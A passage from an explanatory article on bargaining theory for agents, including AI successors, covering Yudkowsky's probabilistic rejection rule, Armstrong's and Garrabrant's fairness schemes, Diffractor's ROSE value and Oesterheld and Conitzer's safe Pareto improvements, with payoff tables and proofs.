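Yudkowsky later published a version, as part of a work of fiction, in which the other side loses slightly by demanding more than a fair share. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who considers an even split fair accepts any offer of $5 or more. If the proposer tries to keep *k* dollars, where *k* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*k*. The proposer's expected gain is then just under *k* ×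 5/*k* = 5 dollars, however much it asks for.

| Proposer keeps | Responder is offered | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | just under 83% | just under 5 | about 3.33 | about 1.67 |
| 7 | 3 | just under 71% | just under 5 | about 2.14 | about 2.86 |
| 8 | 2 | just under 62.5% | just under 5 | about 1.25 | about 3.75 |

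The responder also subtracts a little more from the probability of accepting as the offers get worse, so that a proposer does slightly worse on average with 8:2 than with 6:4.

A responder who rejected everything below $5 would give a well-informed proposer just as much reason to offer an even split. The probabilistic rule does better when the proposer honestly disagrees about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely thinks that 6:4 is fair, a responder with a fixed threshold rejects the offer and both sides get nothing. Under the probabilistic rule, they still reach a deal about five times in six. Compared with agreeing to 6:4, they lose about $1.67 between them on average, of which the proposer loses $1 and the responder the rest. The average loss grows with the disagreement, reaching $3.75 for an 8:2 proposal.

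*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes how its author tried the idea at work. He told his manager in advance how likely he was to stay after each possible performance rating: certain to stay after the highest, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. He had offered to generate the random number in a way the manager could check, but the manager didn't think it necessary. Another reader pointed out that he worked in financial risk management, and that in many other workplaces the announcement would have lost him his colleagues' trust.

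### The rule in the 60/40 game

The rule can also repair the soft policy in the 60/40 game, which failed because a firm opponent could count on getting 60. Suppose instead that each system can choose between a firm policy and a *graduated* one. The graduated policy asks for 50. If it finds that its counterpart is committed to 60, it settles for 40 four times in five and otherwise fights. The average payoffs are:

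| | B is firm | B is graduated |
|---|---|---|
| **A is firm** | 0, 0 | 48, 32 |
| **A is graduated** | 32, 48 | 50, 50 |

A and B each now do better with a graduated policy, whatever the other does, so there is no longer a bargaining problem over which policy to adopt.

This result depends on several conditions. Both systems must regard 50 as the fair split. The graduated successor must be able to recognise a firm successor before acting, and its creator must make it fight when the random draw calls for a fight, even though settling for 40 would be better at that moment. The rule also deters B only if B considers A's policy before committing. If B locks in a firm successor without doing so, the two sides still fight one time in five.

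Readers of *Probabilistic Negotiation* raised this last problem too. One imagined a proposer who had locked in an offer of 20% before learning who the responder would be. The responder can no longer change the offer, and would get $2 of the $10 by accepting it but only $1.25 on average by following the rule. The rule makes sense here only as a policy that proposers could have predicted. Some admirers of the rule also expect it to make commitment races rare among advanced agents.

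How much less than 50 a firm opponent should get depends on how many other agents always give way. A firm policy gets 60 from each of those agents, while a graduated one gets 50. With the payoffs above, being firm becomes the better policy once more than one counterpart in six always gives way. If graduated agents settled with firm ones 83% of the time instead of 80%, a firm agent would average 49.8 against them, and it would do better than a graduated agent even if only one counterpart in fifty always gave way. A comment on Yudkowsky's post made the general point that concessions have to reduce the other side's expected payoff enough to outweigh the temptation created by a few exploitable agents. If such agents tempt everyone into greedier ideas of fairness, the greedy agents will destroy a great deal of value when they meet each other.

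The discussion *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) questions whether the rule is consistent with the advice never to give in to threats. A responder who says "offer me at least $5 or we both get nothing" seems to be making a threat, since carrying it out would hurt the responder, who announces it only to change the proposer's offer. One reply was that sometimes accepting bad offers at least avoids destroying value out of spite. Another was that proposers can use the same rule against greedy responders. If a responder rejects everything below $8, the proposer can offer $8 with a probability just under 5/8, so that the responder averages slightly less than $5. But this doesn't settle which side is threatening the other. Several participants concluded that the answer depends on a standard of fairness, or on what would happen by default, and that the payoffs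 alone may not determine either.

### Armstrong's alternative

The lists of concessions waste value even when both sides are sincere. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful method, in which each side states what it thinks would be fair and then receives the share that the *other* side considers fair for it. In the example above, A thinks B deserves 100 and B thinks A deserves 97, so the result is (97, 100). Both get more than at (94, 97), where their lists met. Armstrong argued that this is the best possible outcome if nobody may get more than the other side thinks they deserve.

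Under Armstrong's scheme, an agent can't raise its own payoff by exaggerating, because its claim affects only what the other side gets. The scheme's main weakness is that an agent can therefore hurt the other side without losing anything itself. If B announces that (90, 110) would be fair, the result becomes (90, 100), so A loses seven points and B loses nothing. B can use this power to punish A or to threaten A during any further negotiation. Since B does equally well whether or not it exaggerates, even a slight wish to see A do badly is enough reason to do so. One critic called agents "pirates" if they care first about their own payoff but, among outcomes equally good for themselves, choose the one that is worst for the other side. Pirates would defeat Armstrong's scheme. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the same exaggerated claim would move the meeting point from (94, 97) to (80, 90), so B would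 lose seven points as well.

Another reader replaced the lists with a continuous *concession function*, which gives, for each payoff the agent might receive, the highest payoff the agent will let the other side have. The function must be increasing, so the agent allows the other side less when it gets less itself. The two agents then settle on the best point that both functions permit. Armstrong's scheme is the limiting case in which the function is flat, and an agent allows the other side its full fair share however badly the agent does.

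With any upward slope, however gentle, an agent that acts out of spite loses points itself. In the running example, each side takes half a point from the other for every point by which it falls short of its own idea of fairness. If both cut this penalty to a tenth of a point, they end up at about (96.7, 99.7), and at a hundredth of a point they come within 0.04 of Armstrong's (97, 100). An agent does better by making its own function flatter if its opponent's function is fixed. The reader who proposed these functions therefore expected agents that choose them well to end up very close to Armstrong's outcome.

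But the flatter function is better only if the opponent's position is fixed. A steeper function gives opponents more reason to accept the agent's idea of fairness, but it wastes more when the disagreement is sincere. The pushovers in the 60/40 game show why a very small penalty may not be enough. An agent therefore has to judge how likely it is to meet honest disagreement and how likely exploitation is, and two agents can disagree about that too.

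### A formal version

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) turned the idea into a mathematical procedure. Each player *i* chooses a strategy, which may be random, and has a utility function *U<sub>i</sub>* over the possible combinations of strategies. Each player also has a *fair set F<sub>i</sub>*, containing the combinations in which that player does not feel exploited. "Fair" has an unusual meaning here, since the set may include combinations in which the player exploits others. The procedure picks a combination that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set.

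The fair sets might have nothing in common, so Garrabrant restricts them. Whatever the other players do, each player must have at least one response that leaves it feeling unexploited. These responses must form a convex set, meaning that a mix of two acceptable responses is also acceptable. They must also vary with the other players' behaviour without sudden gaps. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, guarantees at least one combination of responses that everybody accepts. The set of such combinations is compact, so it contains at least one that is best for the first player. Choosing the best of those for the second player, and so on through the list, produces a Pareto optimum.

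In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. As Garrabrant writes the payoffs, *U*<sub>1</sub> = 2*q* − *p* and *U*<sub>2</sub> = 2*p* − *q*, so that mutual cooperation gives 1 each and mutual defection gives 0. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall 0.1 below 0.8. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome only if

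*U*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *U*<sub>1</sub>),

and player 2's condition is the mirror image. The best outcome that satisfies both has equal payoffs *u*, with *u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*), which gives *u* = 23/30, or about 0.77. Both players cooperate about 77% of the time. Armstrong's scheme would have given them 0.8 each, and each would have got 1 if they had agreed that full cooperation was fair.

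According to *Cooperative Oracles*, the approach is attractive because it makes fair division a task for each individual rather than for the group. Each player specifies only what it will accept, so no one has to persuade the others to adopt a common theory of bargaining.

The players still need some coordination. In another example, player 2 always cooperates and considers this fair, while player 1 accepts any outcome in which it cooperates no more often than player 2. Player 1 may then cooperate with any probability from 0 to 1, and the payoffs range from (2, −1) to (1, 1). All of these outcomes are Pareto optimal. The procedure can pick one arbitrarily because it relies on an oracle, an idealised device that all the players consult about each other's behaviour. Real agents without an oracle would need another way to settle on the same outcome.

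### What the ROSE value adds

Yudkowsky's rule takes the fair outcome as given and allows some waste when an offer departs from it. In 2022, a pseudonymous researcher, Diffractor, proposed the ROSE value as a candidate for the fair outcome and an attempt to remove the waste.

Diffractor wanted a way to divide gains that would not reward players for finding new ways to hurt each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor had criticised an existing method, the CoCo value, for rewarding this. The CoCo value is based on a hypothetical fight in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and it splits the gains from avoiding that fight evenly. If A acquires a weapon that B would pay $1,000 to avoid, A can demand $500 for not using it, even if A would never want to.

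ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". In the version for two players who can pay each other, A moves first, and B chooses the reply that is best for itself. A therefore pays B just enough to choose the reply that is best for the two of them together, and keeps the rest of the gain that its move makes available. B then proposes the best joint plan overall, guarantees A the amount it had already secured, and keeps what is left. The players then swap roles, and each player's ROSE value is the average of its two results.

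Yudkowsky's rule applies when the players disagree about what is fair. Each regards the version that favours itself as fair and refuses to let the other have more than the other would get in that version. If both make concessions according to the rule, they reach a poor outcome for both. They then move to an efficient outcome and share the improvement equally, which gives the ROSE value.

Under ROSE, a good outside alternative strengthens a party's position, but the power to hurt the other party does not. In a simple division of 100 units between A and B, the ROSE value is 50–50. If A acquires a weapon, so that failing to agree leaves A with 0 and B with a loss of 40, the Nash bargaining solution shifts to 70 for A and 30 for B, but the ROSE division remains 50–50. If A instead had an outside alternative worth 20, the most B could credibly claim would fall to 80, and the ROSE division would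 become 60–40.

Diffractor proved that letting players destroy each other's payoffs at no loss to themselves leaves the ROSE value unchanged, provided the damage does not depend on what the other side does. Conditional threats can still work. For example, if A acquired a move that ruins every response by B except those that favour A, A's share would increase, though only in proportion to what A stands to get, not to the harm it could do. Diffractor was unsure whether the ROSE value was the right solution and had no argument that agents would arrive at it from more basic principles.

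When the players cannot pay each other, a bargaining problem may have several ROSE points. If A prefers one and B prefers another, they still have to agree on which to use. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over that choice and expected the remaining disagreement to shrink quickly with each round, but described this only as the best of several bad ideas.

### More than two players

A reader of the 2013 post asked whether the rule should allow some players to do better than fair at the expense of others. Suppose A thinks (10, 10, 10) is a fair division among three players, and the other two propose (8, 9, 13). B would get less than A considers fair, but C would get more. If A accepts because at least one of the others gets less than a fair share, C can secretly pay B 2, leaving both with 11. If A accepts only when every other player gets less than a fair share, C's greed also hurts B,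 even when B agreed with A all along.

Another commenter suggested that when Alice and Bob disagree, each could receive only what the other considers fair, and a third player, Charlie, could receive the remainder so that nothing is wasted. But Charlie would then have a reason to bribe one of them to disagree. The arrangement also requires somebody outside the dispute, so it fails when everybody has to be part of the same deal.

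Garrabrant's procedure allows any number of players, but adding even a powerless one can lead it to select a worse outcome for the others. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player might consider an outcome fair if the other cooperates at least as often as it does. The fair sets then overlap where both cooperate equally often, and mutual cooperation is the only Pareto optimum in this overlap. If a third player with no choices and a payoff of −*U*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>2</sub> is added, any increase in the first two players' total payoff lowers the third's. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, so the procedure may select mutual defection. Garrabrant later generalised the procedure to handle such players.

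Diffractor first extended the ROSE value to many players by grouping them into coalitions and treating each coalition as a single player. In a deliberately silly test case, several housemates share their home with a bomb, which counts as a player and loses a dollar's worth of utility if it doesn't explode. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but this extension gave it a value close to −1, so it would do better by leaving the agreement. Diffractor then replaced the coalitions with a random order in which all the players take the initiative in turn, and proved that nobody receives less than they could guarantee alone. This divides the gains among many players, but Diffractor remained unsure how an agent should deny several opponents more than their fair share at once.

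## Safe Pareto improvements and the argument for them

Unlike Yudkowsky's rule and the ROSE value, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) doesn't need an idea of what is fair. It leaves the agents' demands alone and changes what happens when those demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (conference version 2021, longer journal version 2022) for players who have representatives play a game for them. They asked whether such players can all make themselves better off without knowing how the representatives would have played.

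### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a thinly populated desert that lies between them, because geologists have found oil there. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with or without an army:

- *Demand with military* (DM) means invading the desert.
- *Refrain with military* (RM) means giving up the desert but keeping an army to defend existing territory.
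- *Demand with leader* (DL) means sending only the country's leader to claim the desert.
- *Refrain with leader* (RL) means neither claiming the desert nor raising an army.

If both countries invade, they fight a devastating war. If both send only their leaders, nobody fights. If only one country has an army, it notices the other's weakness and invades. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

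| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other does. In game theory, one action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff no matter what the other players do. Here DM and RM each strictly dominate DL and RL, so both countries raise armies and only the four outcomes at the top left remain.

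Those four outcomes form a bargaining problem much like the 60/40 game. In one equilibrium Aliceland demands and Bobbesia refrains, and in another they swap roles. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each country demands with probability 1/4. They then go to war one time in sixteen, and each gets an average payoff of 0.75.

The two parliaments delegate this choice to commissions, led by Alice and Bob, whose judgement they trust more than their own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country. The instructions are public and binding. But even two brilliant strategists may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, so war remains possible.

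Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that both parliaments change their instructions in two ways. They forbid the commissions to raise an army, which leaves only DL and RL. They also tell the commissions to dislike a clash between the two leaders as much as they would have disliked a war, even though such a clash does the countries no harm. The parliaments could do this by paying Alice and Bob according to a new table:

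| | Bob: DL | Bob: RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice: RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These numbers match the top left of the original table. Alice and Bob therefore face the same choice as before, with the options renamed, and should make it the same way. If Alice would have let Bobbesia have the desert, she still will. If she and Bob would have started a war, they will now both send their leaders. The commissions will be paid as badly as if there had been a war, but each country will get 1 instead of −3.

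Forbidding armies without adding the penalty could leave one country worse off. Each commission would do better by claiming the desert whatever the other did, so both would claim it and each country would get 1. If Alice would otherwise have won the desert, Aliceland would get one point less. With the penalty, the commissions stay as cautious as the prospect of war would have made them, and each country keeps whatever its commission would have won.

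### Why the definition avoids probabilities

Let Γ be the original game and let *u* give the original players' payoffs. A *subset game* Γ<sup>s</sup> lets the representatives choose only from some of the original actions, and it may give them different payoffs to pursue. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the representatives reach when told to play Γ. The original players don't know what this outcome will be, so Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as a random variable. Then Γ<sup>s</sup> is an SPI on Γ if

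*u*(Π(Γ<sup>s</sup>)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every player.

The SPI is strict if some player also has a positive probability of ending up better off. The function *u* is the same on both sides of the inequality, so the commissions' penalty of −3 for a clash of leaders doesn't count against the countries.

"With certainty" is a strong requirement. If the parliaments knew how likely each outcome was, they could calculate their average payoff from delegating and agree on something better. For instance, each country averages 0.75 in the mixed equilibrium, but would average 1 if they tossed a coin for the desert.

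Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that players can usually do this. Players delegate because they are unable or unwilling to analyse the game properly. There is also no generally accepted way to choose among several equilibria, so even an expert may have no good basis for assigning probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. The symmetry of the Demand Game might suggest that the commissions will play the mixed equilibrium, but many games are not symmetric.

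Players who do have expectations may also disagree. If each parliament expects an average payoff of 1.5 from using its own commission, no lottery can give both that much, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 2. Both parliaments could still accept the SPI, since neither has to give up any of the payoff it expects.

This caution rules out some agreements that would benefit both players on average. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the representatives might reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, so that each player averages 2. Agreeing to always play for (3, 3) would raise both averages, but it isn't safe, because whichever player would have received 4 now receives only 3. An SPI can replace a war with an outcome that is better for both players, but it has to leave (4, 0) and (0, 4) as they are because they are already efficient, so no SPI can raise the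 averages in this example.

### Proving that an improvement is safe

To prove that a new game is an SPI, the players need some link between how the representatives would play it and how they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a link an *outcome correspondence*, a rule Φ that assigns to each outcome of one game a set of outcomes of another. They write Γ ∼<sub>Φ</sub> Γ′ if the outcome of Γ′ is certain to lie in the set that Φ assigns to the outcome of Γ. If Φ assigns an outcome the empty set, the representatives never reach that outcome. Correspondences can be reversed and chained, so if Γ corresponds to Γ′ and Γ′ to Γ″, then Γ corresponds to Γ″.

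Their central theorem is that Γ<sup>s</sup> is an SPI on Γ if and only if there is a correspondence from Γ to Γ<sup>s</sup> that never makes any original player worse off. The "if" direction is immediate. For the "only if" direction, if Γ<sup>s</sup> is an SPI, we can assign to each outcome of Γ every outcome of Γ<sup>s</sup> that is at least as good for all the original players. By the definition of an SPI, the actual outcome of Γ<sup>s</sup> always falls in the set assigned to the actual outcome of Γ. The theorem therefore adds no information about how representatives behave, but it is useful because it turns the search for SPIs into the question of which games representatives play alike.

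Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that question with two assumptions:

1. **Removing dominated actions.** Representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and deleting one does not change how they play the rest of the game.
2. **Isomorphic games.** If two games have no strictly dominated actions and are isomorphic, representatives play them in matching ways.

Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and rescaling the payoffs turns one into the other. That is, *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) = *λ<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*′(Φ(*a*)) + *c<sub>i</sub>* for every player *i* and every outcome *a*, where Φ is the renaming and *λ<sub>i</sub>* is positive. If several renamings work, the assumption requires only that one of them describes how the representatives play. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, renaming Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock gives back the same game. If every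 renaming had to describe their play, a representative who played Rock would also have to play Paper.

The proof for the Demand Game takes three steps. The first assumption allows DL and RL to be deleted for both countries, leaving a game with only DM and RM. The second links this smaller game to the commissions' new game, with DM matching DL and RM matching RL. Chaining the two correspondences gives the following result:

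| Outcome by default | Countries get | Outcome under the SPI | Countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

The other twelve outcomes of the original game never occur. Neither country does worse in any row, so the new game is an SPI, and it is strict if there was any chance of war. In the 2021 conference version, Oesterheld and Conitzer set the payoff from war at −5 instead of −3, and the same proof works.

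To show that the two assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book of advice. Each page describes one game without dominated actions and recommends an action, and no two pages describe isomorphic games. The representative deletes the dominated actions from its game, finds the matching page and follows the advice. Alice's book may differ from Bob's, so their representatives may well clash, but they will clash in the game without armies exactly when they would have clashed in the game with armies.

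The guarantee that neither country ends up worse off depends on the books containing fixed advice. If Alice and Bob rolled new dice for each game, the default might have given the desert to Bobbesia while the SPI gave it to Aliceland, leaving Bobbesia worse off. Only each country's average payoff would be sure to improve, from 0.75 to 1 in the mixed equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by supposing that any randomising took place when the books were printed.

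### Why would representatives fear a harmless clash?

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Without it, the Demand Game has no strict SPI, because no single outcome is at least as good for both countries as (2, 0) and (0, 2). But Alice and Bob might not treat an artificial penalty as they would treat a war.

If Alice cares only about her pay, she should act as she would if war were at stake, because a clash of leaders costs her as much as a war would have. The penalty is artificial only from her country's point of view. Oesterheld and Conitzer have this case in mind, since they assume that representatives have no conflicting interests of their own. But a commissioner who also dreads war for its own sake will be bolder when only her salary is at stake.

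A representative who doesn't care about the penalty can make the arrangement unsafe for the other side. Suppose Alice values a clash of leaders at 1, as her country does. She then does better by demanding the desert, whatever Bob does. If Bob cares about the penalty and foresees this, he will refrain, because 0 is better than −3. Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0, compared with the 0.75 Bobbesia would have averaged in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. So before Bobbesia agrees, it needs good evidence that Alice will care about the penalty. Surrogate goals, which build such a penalty into an AI system's own preferences, are one attempt to meet this requirement.

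Names and circumstances can also affect what people choose, even when the payoffs match. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoffs. If Bobbesia's army has backed down in every past dispute, Alice and Bob may both expect it to back down again, but have no such expectation about a meeting between leaders.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the players' decisions belongs in the description of the game. Two games would then count as alike only if their contexts matched too. This defends the assumption but makes it apply to fewer games, since a war and a diplomatic quarrel differ in many ways besides their payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's analysis leaves context out and assumes it makes no difference.

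The first assumption, that dominated actions can safely be ignored, is more conventional, but it holds only if the representatives can't make further binding commitments, delegate to representatives of their own or play the game repeatedly. Conditional commitments, for instance, can lead both players to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though cooperation is strictly dominated. The assumption may therefore fail when an AI system delegates to a successor with strong powers of commitment.

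Small changes to a game can also block the proof. Suppose Aliceland has a second way to invade that gives the same payoffs as DM against an armed Bobbesia and slightly different payoffs against an unarmed one. Deleting DL and RL now leaves Aliceland with three actions, two of them equivalent. The two unarmed actions can't be matched one-to-one with these three, so the two assumptions no longer yield any useful SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer can restore the result by also assuming that deleting one of two equivalent actions makes no real difference. The arrangement between the countries is just as sensible in the changed game, so failing to prove that an SPI exists does not show that the players have nothing to gain.

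### Why each instruction depends on the other

Suppose Bobbesia tells Bob to leave the army at home whatever Aliceland does. Aliceland can then send its army and get 5, leaving Bobbesia with −5. Each country should therefore leave its army at home only if the other does the same.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to do this in a program game. Each country submits a program that lets its representative play the game without armies if the other country's program is identical, and plays DM otherwise. If Aliceland submits anything else, the other country's program plays DM, and the best Aliceland can do is play RM and get 0. Aliceland therefore has no reason to deviate as long as it expects to get at least 0 from the SPI.

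They prove that every SPI can arise in this way from a Nash equilibrium of the program game. The proof assumes that the default gives each player at least its security level (the lowest payoff the others can force on it), which is 0 in the Demand Game. A player that expected less than this from delegation could gain by rejecting the arrangement and accepting the punishment.

The programs compare their texts to avoid an infinite loop. If each country's program ran the other's to see what it would do, both might run forever. But the texts must be identical, so the countries have to coordinate on the exact wording. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this method because it is the simplest. They also mention more flexible kinds of program and a joint contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed it.

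Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem also relies on conditional commitments, but it requires the players to agree on how to share the gains. With the SPI in the Demand Game, Aliceland and Bobbesia only have to agree to replace a war with a harmless clash. They don't have to agree on who should get the desert, because Alice and Bob will settle that as they would have anyway. In other games, the players may also have to choose among several SPIs.

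In some earlier proposals, the changed preferences themselves act as the conditional commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss work by Amartya Sen and Werner Raub in which each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma makes its representative prefer to cooperate if and only if the other representative cooperates. In the Demand Game, the program supplies the condition instead, and the new preferences ensure that each commission stands firm or gives way exactly as it would have with an army.

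### When one player can act alone

Sometimes only one player has to change its instructions, and Oesterheld and Conitzer call the result a *unilateral* SPI. Their simplest example is the Temptation Game. Player 1 chooses between giving in to a temptation (T) and refraining (R), while player 2 chooses between tight control (C) and free access (F). Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
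| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

For player 1, T strictly dominates R, and player 2's best reply to T is C, so by default player 1 gets only 1 and player 2 only 2. If player 1 publicly binds its representative to play R, player 2's best reply is to allow free access, and both get 4. An ordinary commitment is enough here because it leaves each player with an obvious best action.

The Complicated Temptation Game adds a bargaining problem. Two players each deploy a robot, and each robot works on project 1 or project 2. The robots are more effective on the same project, but the players disagree about which project is better. The robots also need a shared resource, which robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can try to steal it (T) or refrain (R), while robot 2 can control access tightly (C) or allow free access (F). In the draft of December 2021, Oesterheld and Conitzer use these payoffs,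 where the number after each letter is the project:

| | Robot 2: C1 | Robot 2: C2 | Robot 2: F1 | Robot 2: F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: T1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Robot 1: T2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Robot 1: R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Robot 1: R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

With these numbers, player 1 prefers that both robots work on project 2, and player 2 prefers that both work on project 1. (The journal version reverses player 1's preference.) Stealing strictly dominates refraining for robot 1, and once robot 2 expects theft, tight control strictly dominates free access. That leaves the four outcomes at the top left, where the robots still have to settle on a project.

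Player 1 can remove the waste by forbidding its robot to steal, since robot 2 then has no reason to control access. But this also changes the bargaining over projects. In the original game, robot 1 gains 1 by joining robot 2 on project 1, and gains 3 by joining it on project 2. Forbidding stealing reduces the gain on project 2 to 2 and leaves the other unchanged, so the robots might settle on a different project, which might leave one of the players worse off.

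Player 1 therefore also gives its robot new preferences, which copy the payoffs it had when it was stealing and robot 2 was controlling access. The new game, in which robot 1 has its new payoffs and player 2's are unchanged, is:

| | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 2, 5 | 1, 2 |
| **R2** | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

Robot 1's payoffs are the same as in the top left of the larger table, and player 2's are all one point higher. The two games are isomorphic, so the robots should choose the same projects as before. Both players gain no matter which projects the robots choose. For instance, if both robots would have worked on project 1, the players' true payoffs rise from (2, 4) to (3, 5). Player 2 doesn't have to change any instructions.

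A player who can commit alone might be tempted to go further. Player 1 could bind its robot to R2 and expect to collect 5 when robot 2 replies with F2. Player 2 would then get 3, less than the 4 it would have received if both robots had settled on project 1 by default.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that making an unfair commitment is sometimes the right way to play. But they warn that the other side may not go along with it, because it may already have committed to retaliating against tricks that leave it worse off, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion. People in ultimatum game experiments often split the money evenly, even though in theory the responder should accept almost nothing. A unilateral SPI gives the other side no such reason to retaliate, and the other side benefits from a reputation for accepting SPIs.

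### How hard SPIs are to find

The Demand Game was designed to have an SPI. Finding one in an arbitrary game, using only the two assumptions, is NP-complete even with two players. This means a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The result holds for unilateral SPIs too.

Deleting the dominated actions is quick. It is harder to find a copy of the remaining game among the original game's actions in which every outcome is at least as good for every player. This resembles searching a large network for a smaller one with a particular pattern of links, which is a standard hard problem. If the players have *m* actions between them and *l* survive the deletions, the time required is at most on the order of *m<sup>l</sup>*. For the Demand Game this is 8<sup>4</sup>, or 4,096, which is trivial for a computer, but the number becomes unmanageable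 when many actions survive.

The problem becomes much easier if the players can invent new actions. The representatives then choose among meaningless *tokens*, and the original players decide in advance what outcome each combination of tokens will produce. They might tell Alice and Bob to choose as if they were playing the game with armies. But if both choose to invade, the countries will carry out (RM, RM) instead.

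To find an SPI of this kind, the players consider each outcome that the representatives might reach. They use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether some lottery over the available outcomes would be better for at least one player and no worse for the others. If so, they replace the outcome with that lottery. Otherwise, they keep the outcome. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

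Tokens would help in the 60/40 game, which has no harmless equivalent of a fight. The two systems could have their successors choose between tokens labelled 60 and 40 and treat a clash of 60s as worth nothing, as before, but arrange for a clash to actually result in a 50–50 split. They could do the same when both successors choose 40, which would otherwise leave 20 units unclaimed. In the mixed equilibrium, each system's average would rise from 40 to 50. Both systems must build this arrangement into their successors, and the successors must be able to recognise it in each other before they start fighting.

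Tokens also require more coordination. The representatives have to choose tokens, see each other's choices and then carry out a joint plan. In some games, being able to coordinate would change the payoffs. For example, drivers who play Chicken are admired for accepting a grave risk, so they may not be admired if everyone knows the cars will stop in time.

### Inferring safe improvements from other assumptions

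Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study what would follow from other assumptions, which matters to anyone who doubts one of these two. Their analysis covers any set of games and any set of assumed correspondences. In their setting, a principal chooses which game some agents will play. The principal might want to help all the agents, only one of them, or itself, so they use the more general term *safe improvements*.

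They treat each game as an unknown whose value is the outcome the agents would reach. Each assumed correspondence between two games limits which pairs of outcomes can occur together. The result is a *binary constraint structure*, a type of problem that computer scientists have studied for decades. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every solution, meaning every combination of outcomes across the games that fits the assumptions.

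Deciding whether this holds is co-NP-complete in general. One solution in which the new game does worse refutes a proposed improvement, but confirming the improvement may require ruling out an enormous number of solutions. A quicker method repeatedly combines known correspondences by chaining, reversing or intersecting them until nothing new appears, but in general it can miss conclusions that do follow.

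Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the quick method misses nothing if the assumptions are *max-closed*. This means that the outcomes of each game can be ranked so that whenever a correspondence allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The ranking need not reflect anybody's preferences.

Both of the original assumptions are max-closed, and so are two others that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider. The first is that agents play a pure Nash equilibrium, which involves no randomising, whenever one exists. They find this questionable in games with several equilibria. The second concerns games in which two players can each take a risky or a cautious action, and both do best if both take the risk. If a change in payoffs only makes the risky action more attractive, a player who would have taken the risk before should still take it. A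 player who would have been cautious might now do either.

The new results also clarify why SPIs can be hard to find. The earlier NP-completeness proof covered only SPIs that the players could establish by combining correspondences in certain ways. The 2025 paper shows that no other valid argument from the same two assumptions would find more. Finding SPIs is hard in the earlier setting because the players can create so many games by rewriting their representatives' preferences. A principal that has a short list of games and relies on max-closed assumptions can find all the safe improvements quickly.

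The general hardness result depends on allowing much more varied assumptions, which link particular equilibria of one game to particular equilibria of another. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that payoffs alone would never justify such links, but focal points might. If names and history affect how representatives play, a principal may therefore be unable to use the simple rule about isomorphic games and may also find it much harder to work out which changes are safe.

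## How AI systems could carry out a safe Pareto improvement

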